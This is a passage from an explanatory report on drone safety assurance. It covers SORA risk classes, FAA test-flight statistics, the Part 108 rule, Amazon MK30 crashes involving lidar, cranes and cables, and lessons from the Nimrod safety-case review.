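**Ground risk.** The operator first looks up a ground risk class in a table, using the drone's size, its speed and the highest population density it will fly over. A drone between one and three metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second, is in class 6 over 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre and in class 3 over fewer than five. Each step up in class represents roughly a tenfold increase in risk.

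**Mitigations.** The operator can then lower the class by showing that a measure reduces the harm. CAA Norway, whose online calculator follows SORA 2.5, lists reductions of one or two classes for people sheltered indoors, one for observers on the ground, and one or two for a device that softens the impact, such as a parachute. The reduction depends on how effective the measure is and how well the operator can prove it. In the example, the operator claims one class for sheltering and one for the parachute, which gives a final class of 4.

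The operator also assigns the flight one of four air risk classes, from ARC-a to ARC-d, based on how often the drone is likely to meet manned aircraft. Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet is normally ARC-c over a town and ARC-b over the countryside. An operator with good local air traffic data may be able to argue that a particular suburb belongs in ARC-b.

The two classes together determine the SAIL, which corresponds to a tolerable rate of losing control. The last column shows how many flight hours without a loss of control would demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, as earlier for cars.

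| Operation over the suburb | Ground / air class | SAIL | Tolerable losses of control | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 6 / b | V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| Sheltering | 5 / b | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Sheltering and parachute | 4 / b | III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Sheltering and parachute, more air traffic | 4 / c | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |

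The operator doesn't have to fly all these hours. Instead, the SAIL sets how thoroughly it must meet a list of operational safety objectives, covering areas such as the drone's design, maintenance, radio link and crew training. At low assurance, the operator largely declares that it meets an objective. At medium assurance it must supply evidence, and at high assurance an independent body must check that evidence. For example, the objective that a competent company built the drone needs only low assurance at SAIL III but high assurance at SAIL V.

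SORA therefore works like a safety case in which the argument is already written and the operator supplies the evidence. This helps small companies and makes applications easier to compare, but an operator can work through every objective without asking whether its drone has a hazard that the list doesn't mention. A mistake in a mitigation claim can also set the required level of evidence too low. For example, if the parachute fails whenever the drone loses electrical power, an operation approved at SAIL III may need the evidence required for SAIL IV.

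The choice of population density can have just as large an effect. If 90% of a route crosses fields with 20 people per square kilometre and 10% crosses the suburb, the average density is 218, which would put the drone in class 5 instead of class 6. Operators have tended to use such averages, according to the consultancy Egis, but the SORA guidelines explain that averaging suits manned aviation better, because passengers are exposed for the whole flight. A drone endangers different people along its route, so time spent over fields does not reduce the risk to people in the suburb when it flies over them.

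### Test flights without a failure

The United States has relied more directly on test flights. Under the FAA's durability and reliability process, a maker flies its drone for an agreed number of hours without a serious failure, and the FAA then certifies the design. Only drones that the agency considers low-risk are eligible. *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a study by the FAA-funded university group ASSURE, lists the conditions, including a maximum height of 400 feet, no flights over open-air crowds, no more than 20 drones per pilot, and kinetic energy of at most 25,000 foot-pounds. The M2 has about 2,000 foot-pounds at cruising speed, so the low-risk category includes drones that could easily kill someone.

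A test flight fails if the drone crashes, goes out of control, leaves its permitted area or makes an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. The FAA proposed to certify the M2 only for flight over areas up to the maximum population density "demonstrated by test". Under the three factors above, ten times as many people below means ten times as many deaths per crash, so the maker has to demonstrate a loss rate ten times lower, which takes ten times as many flight hours.

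The proposal doesn't contain the number of hours. The FAA settles that with each applicant in a separate document, the means of compliance. But anyone can calculate what a given number would establish:

| Hours without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance that a drone failing once in 1,000 hours passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 hours | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 hours | 37% |
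| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | Almost none |

The test would take 3,000 hours for the M2 over the invented suburb. Three drones flying eight hours a day could finish it in about four months, whereas RAND's hundred cars would need 12.5 years to finish their test.

Aviation Week's *FAA Awards Type Certification For Matternet M2 Drone* (2022) reports that the FAA certified the M2 in September 2022 after a four-year evaluation. It was the first delivery drone to be certified, and Matternet said it had made over 20,000 commercial flights by then. If each lasted ten minutes, they would total about 3,300 hours. With no losses, that would be just enough to support a loss rate of one in 1,000 hours. But another M2 had come down in Zurich in January 2019, before the crash near the children. With two losses, the record rules out only rates above about one in 530 hours.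 Matternet has since changed the drone, so its older flights are weaker evidence about the certified version.

The FAA (2022) also changed the basis for the hours in its final criteria for a similar drone, the Flirtey F4.5, replacing population density with the limits prescribed for the drone's operating environment. ASSURE describes a move to "reliability categories", which disrupted applicants' budgets and test plans. Its researchers followed several makers through the process and found that an initial estimate of 90 days was far too optimistic. After two and a half years, only a few companies had reached the critical flight tests.

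The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued that a maker should not automatically have to restart its count of test flight hours after a failure if engineers have found and fixed the cause. The FAA replied in its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for a drone made by Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, that it would decide case by case, depending on how much redesign was necessary. Keeping the old hours is justified only if the fix worked and broke nothing else, but restarting gives the maker another chance to pass by luck. A drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The FAA's proposal for the M2 partly guards against this by requiring the report to include every flight of a test drone once testing has begun.

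**Extreme conditions.** A high total of flight hours can include little testing in difficult conditions. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) generally requires at least three flights at each extreme, such as the highest temperature, the maximum distance from the transmitter or each type of weather the maker wants approved. With 95% confidence, three flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63% per flight. A drone that crashes on one in five rainy flights would still complete three rainy flights about half the time.

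The M2 proposal requires the maker to "verify by test all software that may impact the safe operation" of the drone. It doesn't define how much testing would be enough for a learned detector, which has no complete specification. ASTM requires the drone's configuration to stay the same throughout the demonstration, so the flight hours don't automatically apply to a detector the maker retrains afterwards.

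### Part 108

The existing US rules, Part 107, require a pilot or observers to keep most commercial drones in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. This makes routine delivery impractical. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow flights beyond visual line of sight without individual waivers.

The FAA missed two deadlines for the final rule. An executive order set the first for 1 February 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), and Congress set the second for 7 December. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that on 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The final text may differ from the proposal described here.

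Part 108 would replace the certification that Matternet went through with a much lighter process. Drones would not need airworthiness certificates. According to FlightGlobal, the manufacturer would submit a declaration that the drone meets certain standards, and the FAA would have to approve the declaration. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the framework as performance-based, with standards agreed by industry as part of the evidence.

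Requirements for operators would increase across five categories of population density. A company with a simple permit could fly in Categories 1 to 3, but it would need an operating certificate to fly in the two densest categories, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. Certificate holders would also need a safety management system.

Much of the statistical evidence would come after approval. According to an FAA fact sheet, operators would report the total flight hours of each drone, along with unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and certain malfunctions. This would improve on the federal crash reports for automated cars, which lack mileage. If the FAA published the data, outsiders could calculate how often each operator lost control of its drones per flight hour. They could also check whether the manufacturers' declarations were justified, though only after the drones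 had been flying over people for some time.

### What Zipline's and Wing's flights support

Zipline, an American company that began by delivering blood in Rwanda, announced in April 2024 that it had made one million commercial deliveries and flown more than 70 million miles. It announced its two millionth delivery in January 2026. Wing reported over 350,000 deliveries by January 2024. These are the companies' own counts.

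At about 60 mph, Zipline's 70 million miles equal about 1.2 million flight hours. If none of those flights killed anyone, the rule of three excludes death rates above about 2.6 per million hours. That limit is close to the European target of one per million hours, but demonstrating the target would take about 180 million miles without a death.

The result also depends on where the drones flew. Zipline built up most of that record with fixed-wing aircraft that drop parcels by parachute, often over the African countryside. Its newer drones hover over American homes and lower the parcel on a line. If an American suburb has ten times as many people below as the routes in the record, the same aircraft with the same failure rate would cause ten times as many deaths per hour there. The old flights are still useful evidence about any engines, batteries and navigation that the two designs share.

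Deaths are also a poor measure of how reliable a drone is. In the M2 example, a fleet would lose control about 1,000 times for each death, so a company could have hundreds of crashes and still truthfully report that it had never killed anyone. The number of crashes and emergency landings would be much more informative. Wing's total of 350,000 successful deliveries cannot establish how often its drones lose control, because it doesn't include the losses. At an assumed ten minutes each, the deliveries come to about 58,000 hours. With no losses of control, that would support a rate of about one in 19,000 hours, and with five, one in 5,500. Either rate would be good enough for SAIL III.

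### Avoiding other aircraft

Drones seldom meet manned aircraft at low altitude, so flight tests can't measure how often they would collide. Developers argue from simulation instead. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the chance of a near collision with the avoidance system divided by the chance without it. A near collision normally means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk.

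The simulated encounters come from an encounter model. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, used recorded radar tracks to work out how often aircraft turn, climb and change speed, and how likely each change is to follow another. A computer then generates a very large number of realistic encounters and simulates each one twice, with and without the avoidance system.

Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 20,000 near collisions without the collision avoidance system and 3,000 with it, a ratio of 0.15. Of those 3,000, the system might have failed to prevent 2,000 and caused the other 1,000 by turning the drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it. Engineers examine the two groups separately because more sensitive settings usually reduce the number the system fails to prevent but increase the number it causes. ACAS Xu, whose small neural networks researchers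 have partly verified by proof, gives this kind of collision avoidance advice.

A developer can use the ratio to check whether a drone meets a collision target. Under SORA, the target in uncontrolled airspace is fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours. If a drone has one close encounter per 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those encounters would end in a collision with nobody reacting, it would collide once per million hours. Its avoidance system then needs a ratio of 0.1 or lower to meet the target.

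The simulation is only as good as the model and its assumptions about the sensors. Radar covers the lowest few hundred feet poorly, yet that is where delivery drones fly and where they are likely to meet helicopters and crop-dusting aircraft. Many avoidance systems also depend on ADS-B, a signal with which an aircraft broadcasts its position. If 80% of aircraft broadcast and the system achieves a ratio of 0.1 against them, but it cannot detect the other 20%, the overall ratio is

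0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

More than 70% of the remaining risk comes from the aircraft that don't broadcast, so improving how the software responds to those that do would reduce the risk only a little.

Right of way is the main dispute over Part 108. The FAA proposed that manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position should generally give way to drones. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists exceptions for Classes B and C (the busier controlled airspace), aircraft taking off or landing at airports and heliports, and the most densely populated areas. Drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Classes B and C and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed right of way, and the agency reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about cheaper broadcasting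 devices.

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. Other commenters told the FAA that the technology would be too expensive and that its value was unproven. AOPA has the stronger safety argument, because the FAA's proposal relies on a pilot noticing and avoiding a drone little more than a metre across. Requiring every low-flying aircraft to broadcast would address much of the same risk, but it would put the burden on pilots who were using the airspace before drones. Ryan also reports that the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft.

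### Obstacles the drone has not met

Modelers can draw on decades of radar tracks for aircraft, but they have no comparable record of every crane, cable and tree that a drone may meet near the ground. The US tests do little to fill this gap. Under the M2 proposal, makers must demonstrate that a drone can detect and avoid aircraft and obstacles only if they request approval for that feature. ASTM lists towers and long structures among the scenarios to consider "as applicable".

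The FAA had suggested a stricter requirement for Wing's drone, under which the maker must show by test that any landing "always stays well clear of all people and other obstacles". Wing and three industry groups objected that neither a human nor a machine could meet this standard. They were right that no finite number of tests can establish "always". A maximum failure rate per encounter would have been testable.

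Flight hours are a poor substitute for such a rate. Suppose a drone encounters an unmapped crane once every 5,000 hours on average and, because of a functional insufficiency, fails to avoid half of them. It would then hit one about every 10,000 hours. A 3,000-hour test would have a 55% chance of including no encounter and a 74% chance of including no collision, so it would probably not reveal the insufficiency. If the operator then moved to a district with 50 times as many of these cranes, the drone would hit one about every 200 hours.

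Good weather makes the test even less informative, because learned perception may detect a crane against a clear sky but miss it in rain or low sun. To show with 95% confidence that the drone misses fewer than one crane in 100, the maker needs about 300 encounters without a miss, which would take 1.5 million hours of ordinary flying. The maker therefore has to set up the encounters, using different kinds of cranes and cables, in the rain and poor light in which the drone will fly.

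## Amazon's MK30 delivery drone: an altitude error, a crane and overhead cables

Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery arm, began commercial flights with its MK30 drone in November 2024. Over the next two years, MK30s shut off their motors in mid-air, flew into a crane and caught their propellers on overhead cables. The accidents had different causes, and in several of them ordinary software or a ground procedure failed.

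### The drone and its emergency landing

The MK30 weighs up to 83 pounds (38 kg) with a five-pound parcel on board, according to the FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025). Six propellers lift it vertically, and wings carry it in forward flight. It flies a planned route, descends over the customer's garden, drops the parcel from about 13 feet and climbs away vertically. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives a top cruising speed of 73 mph and a service radius of about 7.5 miles. At that speed the drone has roughly 15,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, about seven times as much as Matternet's M2.

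The FAA document describes the drone's sensing only as "a camera and avionics system that has redundancy for critical systems". The drone also uses lidar to measure its height. The software that finds obstacles and clear ground in camera images is probably learned, while the logic that stops the motors after landing appears to be ordinary hand-written code. Neither the FAA nor the accident reports confirm either inference.

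Amazon calls the drone's main fallback a "safe contingent landing". If the drone meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, or if several systems fail, it switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. Like Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, this fallback needs working perception, which may be what has failed.

Amazon tested the landing on 21 February 2025 at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a small drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended as intended and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical failure, so this looks like a functional insufficiency. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.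 However, the coded findings list that failure under the pilot's control of the aircraft, so a search of the codes for software failures could miss this crash.

The table lists the accidents and unplanned landings described in press or official accounts. DroneXL (2025) is the source for the May landing, DroneXL for the Goodyear landing, and FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* for the Richardson crash.

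| Date | Place | Event | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Pendleton test range | Two drones collide during a test of flight with a dead motor | Not published |
| December 2024 | Pendleton test range | Two drones cut their motors in flight | Probably ordinary software, with no effective backup |
| February 2025 | Pendleton test range | Drone hits a cart, takes off again and crashes | Perception or planning |
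| May 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | "Precautionary" landing at an apartment complex | Not published |
| October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit one crane | Ground procedure; role of onboard sensing unknown |
| October 2025 | Goodyear, Arizona | Unplanned landing on a pavement | Not published |
| November 2025 | Waco, Texas | Propeller catches an internet cable | Perception or choice of path |
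| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | Drone hits an apartment building | Not published |
| November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | Drone hits a cable, loses a propeller and lands on a garage | Perception or choice of path |

### December 2024: motors off at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing new software at Pendleton. An MK30 dropped a parcel at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) the software cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later the same thing happened to a second MK30 at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, faulty lidar readings had led the software to treat both drones as already on the ground.

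Raindrops reflect lidar's laser pulses, as the ground does. If the software accepts a faint reflection from a drop just below the sensor, it calculates a height of almost zero. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* adds that the update had increased the sensors' sensitivity, which fits that explanation.

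FLYING, however, reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* copies the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which does not mention weather. Both accounts could be true if the weather record came from a station that missed a light shower. For the February crash, the NTSB relied on an airport station one nautical mile away.

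All the accounts blame the update, but the remedy also depends on whether the fault required rain. If it did, Amazon could have kept its drones out of the rain while it worked on a correction; otherwise, no weather limit would have helped. Amazon reported a related problem in Arizona, where dust could in "extremely rare cases" cause a wrong altitude reading. A safety case should therefore treat any single lidar height reading as doubtful, whatever the weather.

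Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs underneath the drone that the ground pushed in on landing. Amazon left them off the MK30. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Nothing presses the prongs in flight, so a wrong lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing.

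Suppose, as an invented example, that the lidar falsely indicates a landing once in 1,000 flights and each switch sticks in the "landed" position once in 10,000. If the three fail independently, the calculation used earlier for a car's three sensors gives about a one-in-five-million chance per flight that at least two are wrong together, compared with one in 1,000 for the lidar alone. Three lidars running the same software would help much less, because they could all misread the same shower. The switches could also have a common-cause failure, such as mud jamming both prongs. If that happened once in 100,000 flights, it would account for nearly all the remaining risk.

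A simple software check might also have caught the error. An object takes about 3.7 seconds to fall 66 metres, so a reading that drops from 66 metres to zero any faster must be wrong. The accounts of the crashes do not give the rate at which the readings changed. The MK30 also seems to have another way to measure height, since flight data from a later accident include altitude above sea level, which lidar alone cannot measure.

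Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes. The spokesperson also said that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors and that regulators had validated the design. Removing a sensor is acceptable if something independent takes over its job. But if the replacement was on the drones in December, it failed twice in four minutes. If Amazon added it later, the drones had been flying without it. The company has declined to describe how its altitude sensing works. Regulators' approval is also weak evidence, because the FAA had approved the MK30 for commercial service before the crashes.

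The test range served its purpose, since the faulty update destroyed two drones at an empty site and not over a suburb. Amazon paused its commercial service in January 2025. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause and cited the dust problem. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

### October 2025: two drones, one crane

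On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights from Amazon's depot in Tolleson hit the same mobile crane about 1.25 miles away. The times below come from the NTSB's factual reports, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports and in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
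| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone powers up at the depot |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet short of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet beyond the crane |
| About midday | Next scan due |

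Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. To fly safely, Amazon needed the route to be clear whenever a drone passed, but the morning scan could support only the claim that it was clear at 06:58. A crane that workers can raise in half an hour is an obvious defeater for the inference that the route stayed clear after the scan. This crane was already on site during the scan, but its boom was still down.

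The scans were about five hours apart. The crane had been up for roughly two hours when the first drone hit it, and without the strikes it could have stood there for another two before the next scan. After midday, there may have been no more scans before the day's flights ended. If ten drones an hour used a route, a crane raised at a random moment between the two scans would endanger 25 flights on average. Hourly scans would reduce that to five. To close the gap entirely, Amazon would need live information, such as from a camera that watches the area continuously or reliable detection on the drone. It could also ask builders to report cranes before raising them.

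The planned route, about 200 feet above the ground, was barely higher than the crane's tip, which was at about 197 feet. That model of crane reaches 300 feet when fully extended. A route at 350 feet would clear it and stay under the drone's 400-foot limit, but would bring the drones closer to manned aircraft.

**Why the second drone took off.** The second drone left the depot more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. The NTSB does not report when Amazon's staff noticed the loss, or whether any rule required them to hold other flights. Such a rule could stop all departures on a route when a drone stops transmitting in flight, until someone knows why. Software could apply it within seconds, without perception or diagnosis. Waymo's two collisions with one towed pickup had exposed the same weakness in a fleet of cars. The pilots' association AOPA told the FAA that the double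 strike seemed to indicate a "systemic problem", and the timing of the second departure supports AOPA on this point.

The weather was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility, and the crane was stationary. Neither factual report explains why the drones failed to avoid it or mentions onboard obstacle detection. The MK30 may not check for structures while cruising, which would be a gap in its specification. Alternatively, its perception system may have missed the boom, or detected it too late for the drone to turn. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and only the last two would involve a failure of the perception software, which may be learned.

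The flight data do not rule out a late reaction by the drones. The crane operator estimated that they struck at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone was still at about 200 feet when its data stopped, a second and a half from the crane at cruising speed. Either the estimate is too low or the drone dropped sharply at the end. The second drone fell from 200 to 60 feet in four seconds, according to its data, and ended on the far side of the crane. This suggests that it was falling after the impact, but according to FLYING, it is unclear whether the descent began before the impact.

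Amazon resumed flights two days later, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. That was enough time to change a ground procedure, but hardly enough to retrain a detector and test it on cranes.

### Two cables, a year apart

On 18 November 2025, less than two weeks after service began in Waco, an MK30 delivered a parcel to a back garden and, as it climbed away, caught a propeller on what Amazon called "a thin, overhead internet cable", according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The drone made a safe contingency landing with some propeller damage. Amazon reported the strike to the FAA and paid for the cable.

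A drone in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, did almost the same thing on 20 November 2026 after delivering a bottle of shampoo. The customer watched it rise beneath a fibre-optic cable. "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did," he told a local broadcaster, as quoted in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026). This drone lost a propeller, flew out of control and hit a neighbour's garage. It also became tangled in power lines, and the utility briefly cut a home's electricity to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating.

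### Why wires are hard to detect

A thin cable fills very little of a camera image. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, each pixel near the centre covers about a centimetre at a distance of 10 metres. A cable one centimetre thick is about one pixel wide at that distance and a third of a pixel wide at 30 metres. Engineers often shrink images before feeding them to a neural network, and shrinking can blend such a thin line into the branches or sky behind it.

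After detecting a cable, the software still has to work out how far away it is. With two cameras side by side, it can do this by finding the same point in both images and measuring how far that point has shifted. But a horizontal cable looks the same all along its length, so the software cannot tell which points match. Lidar doesn't need to match points, but the gaps between its pulses widen with distance. Neighbouring pulses 0.2 degrees apart are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres, and a thin cable can lie between them. Human pilots often look for the poles instead, which also helps software if the poles are in view.

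These difficulties would better explain a drone hitting a wire at cruising speed than the incidents in Waco and Huntington Woods. A drone hovering at 13 feet is only about two metres below a cable at 20 feet, so the cable would be several pixels wide in the image if a camera was pointing upwards. The MK30 can apparently sense some things above it, since it detected the small drone in the February test.

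The drone might not need to detect the cable. If it descends vertically without touching anything, that column of air is clear, and it can go back up the same way. The FAA document describes a vertical climb after the package drop, so a drone that rises into a cable has probably drifted, moved sideways or come down at an angle. Ordinary software could limit that movement or return the drone to its descent path before it climbs. The published accounts do not give either drone's exact path.

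The MK30's propeller design may also have made the strikes worse. Bloomberg reported that its propellers are more exposed than those of the MK27, which Amazon enclosed so that the drone could land in gardens. An enclosure adds weight but could keep a cable away from the blades.

### What changed after Waco

The obvious change was the scale of the service. FLYING reported after the Waco strike that Amazon had given no delivery total since passing 100 deliveries in 2023. A year later, according to Kimmins, the company was making nearly 6,000 a day. Amazon's quoted statements about Waco mentioned the landing, the lack of injuries and the repair, but no change to how the drone avoids wires. Amazon may have made such a change without announcing it, but if so, it did not prevent the second strike.

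The NTSB declined to investigate the Waco incident because it was a "non-action event" under the agency's rules. That is understandable for a broken cable, but the hazard was the same as in Huntington Woods. The outcome of each flight probably depended on how much the cable damaged the propellers, so an agency that investigates only serious outcomes will miss some of the best warnings.

### What flight hours could have revealed

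Amazon has not published its fleet's flight hours, but the delivery figure allows a rough estimate. If the service grew steadily from almost nothing at the time of Waco to 6,000 deliveries a day, and an average flight takes ten minutes, the fleet would have made about 1.1 million deliveries in some 180,000 hours in the year between the two strikes. The true total could be much lower if growth came mostly towards the end.

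Two known crashes fall in that period, in Richardson and Huntington Woods. On these assumptions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about one in 29,000 hours, well below the one in 10,000 allowed under SORA at SAIL IV. This supports Amazon's statement that incidents are "extremely rare", if the press reported every crash.

One cable strike in 1.1 million deliveries is consistent with a true rate between one in 200,000 and one in 40 million. Amazon's goal is 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, which would mean about 450 strikes a year at a rate of one per 1.1 million.

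Test flights were very unlikely to reveal this hazard. The FAA expects up to 48 flights a day at Pendleton, five days a week, or about 12,000 a year. At the same strike rate, a year of testing would have about a 1% chance of including a cable strike. The real chance would be even lower, because the site is an airport with few or no trees, unlike a street of back gardens crossed by cables. Test flights were much more likely to reveal the altitude fault, which brought down two drones within minutes.

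Amazon could have measured the weakness in its crane procedure without waiting for a crash. Whenever the midday scan found a crane that had gone up since the morning scan, drones had flown without protection from it for part of the morning. If crews logged six such cranes in 300 days, managers would know that the procedure failed on one day in 50, even if no drone had hit a crane.

Amazon's delivery flights could provide similar evidence about cables. If one delivery in ten passes within a few metres of a wire, the present fleet's 6,000 deliveries a day would produce 600 encounters. Half a day's flying would then supply the 300 separate encounters needed to test for a miss rate below one in 100. Staff could check a sample of the recorded images by hand and count how often the software missed the wire.

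## Who checks a safety case: the Nimrod review and the new vehicle laws

Counting missed cables improves safety only if someone compares the count with the claims in the safety case and acts on any difference. The best documented failure of this kind of checking involved the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). The aircraft's safety case, finished in 2005, described it as safe. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

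### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The hazard came from conventional engineering, not software, and the safety case was the procedure that should have caught it.

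The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, a figure quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base took part, and very few knew the document existed.

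Officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation, even though about 40% of the risks were still open or had no proper mitigation, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. A reader didn't need to understand fuel systems to object to so many unresolved risks. The project had an independent adviser, but that was not enough to prevent the sign-off.

The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying were weaker evidence of safety than the people involved assumed. According to the review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, they widely believed that this record meant the aircraft was "safe anyway". By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all we know is that 30 years have passed without a fatal fire of this kind, there is a one-in-seven chance of one in the next five. The aircraft had also changed. British Aerospace had fitted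 the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989, and the fleet was ageing and flying more. The review says that a hot-air duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was complete, should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults common to military safety cases. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft drew huge GSN diagrams, some of them yards long. Finished documents sat on shelves while the equipment aged. Auditors checked the process rather than the argument, a limitation that also seems to apply to TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo's safety case programme. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases.

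Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Robotaxi companies already run their own fleets and write their own safety cases, so the people writing them should know the system well, but they may also share the company's assumptions. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that projects too often lack people with the skills to challenge a safety case.

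### Evidence that could have come out differently

Nancy Leveson's warning about confirmation bias applies to safety cases in general, not only to tree diagrams. Drew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a related failing they call "probative blindness", in which a safety activity raises people's confidence even though it could never have revealed a problem.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offer a partial answer in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want people writing a safety case to ask how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim and how strongly it supports the opposite. An invented example shows why this helps. In it, a reviewer starts out 50% sure of a claim, and the audits in the second row are independent.

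| Evidence | Chance of this result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process audit passes | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Ten process audits pass | 90% | 35% | 72% |
| One demanding test passes | 95% | 10% | 90% |

If a dangerous car would pass an audit nine times out of ten, passing it is little evidence that a car is safe. Ten such audits together are still weaker evidence than one good test. The percentages are guesses, but estimating how often an unsafe system would pass is enough to show the reviewer which evidence is weak.

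Some researchers go further and calculate a single confidence figure for the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed such methods and showed that they can give implausible results. One simple method is to multiply the confidence in each sub-claim. Five sub-claims that are each 95% certain then give 77%. Splitting each into four smaller claims, also 95% certain, lowers the result to 36%, although nothing about the car has changed. Averaging avoids this, but if four sub-claims were certain and the fifth, that the car has brakes, were false, the argument would still score 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby's measures are less likely to give such results when reviewers apply them to one step of the argument at a time.

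### Looking for defeaters

Another reply to Leveson is to write down the reasons for doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a track test in which the car failed to yield. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it is false, such as test recordings made only in summer. Winter recordings may resolve the second doubt, but extra data can't resolve the failed track test, so the maker has to change the car or the claim.

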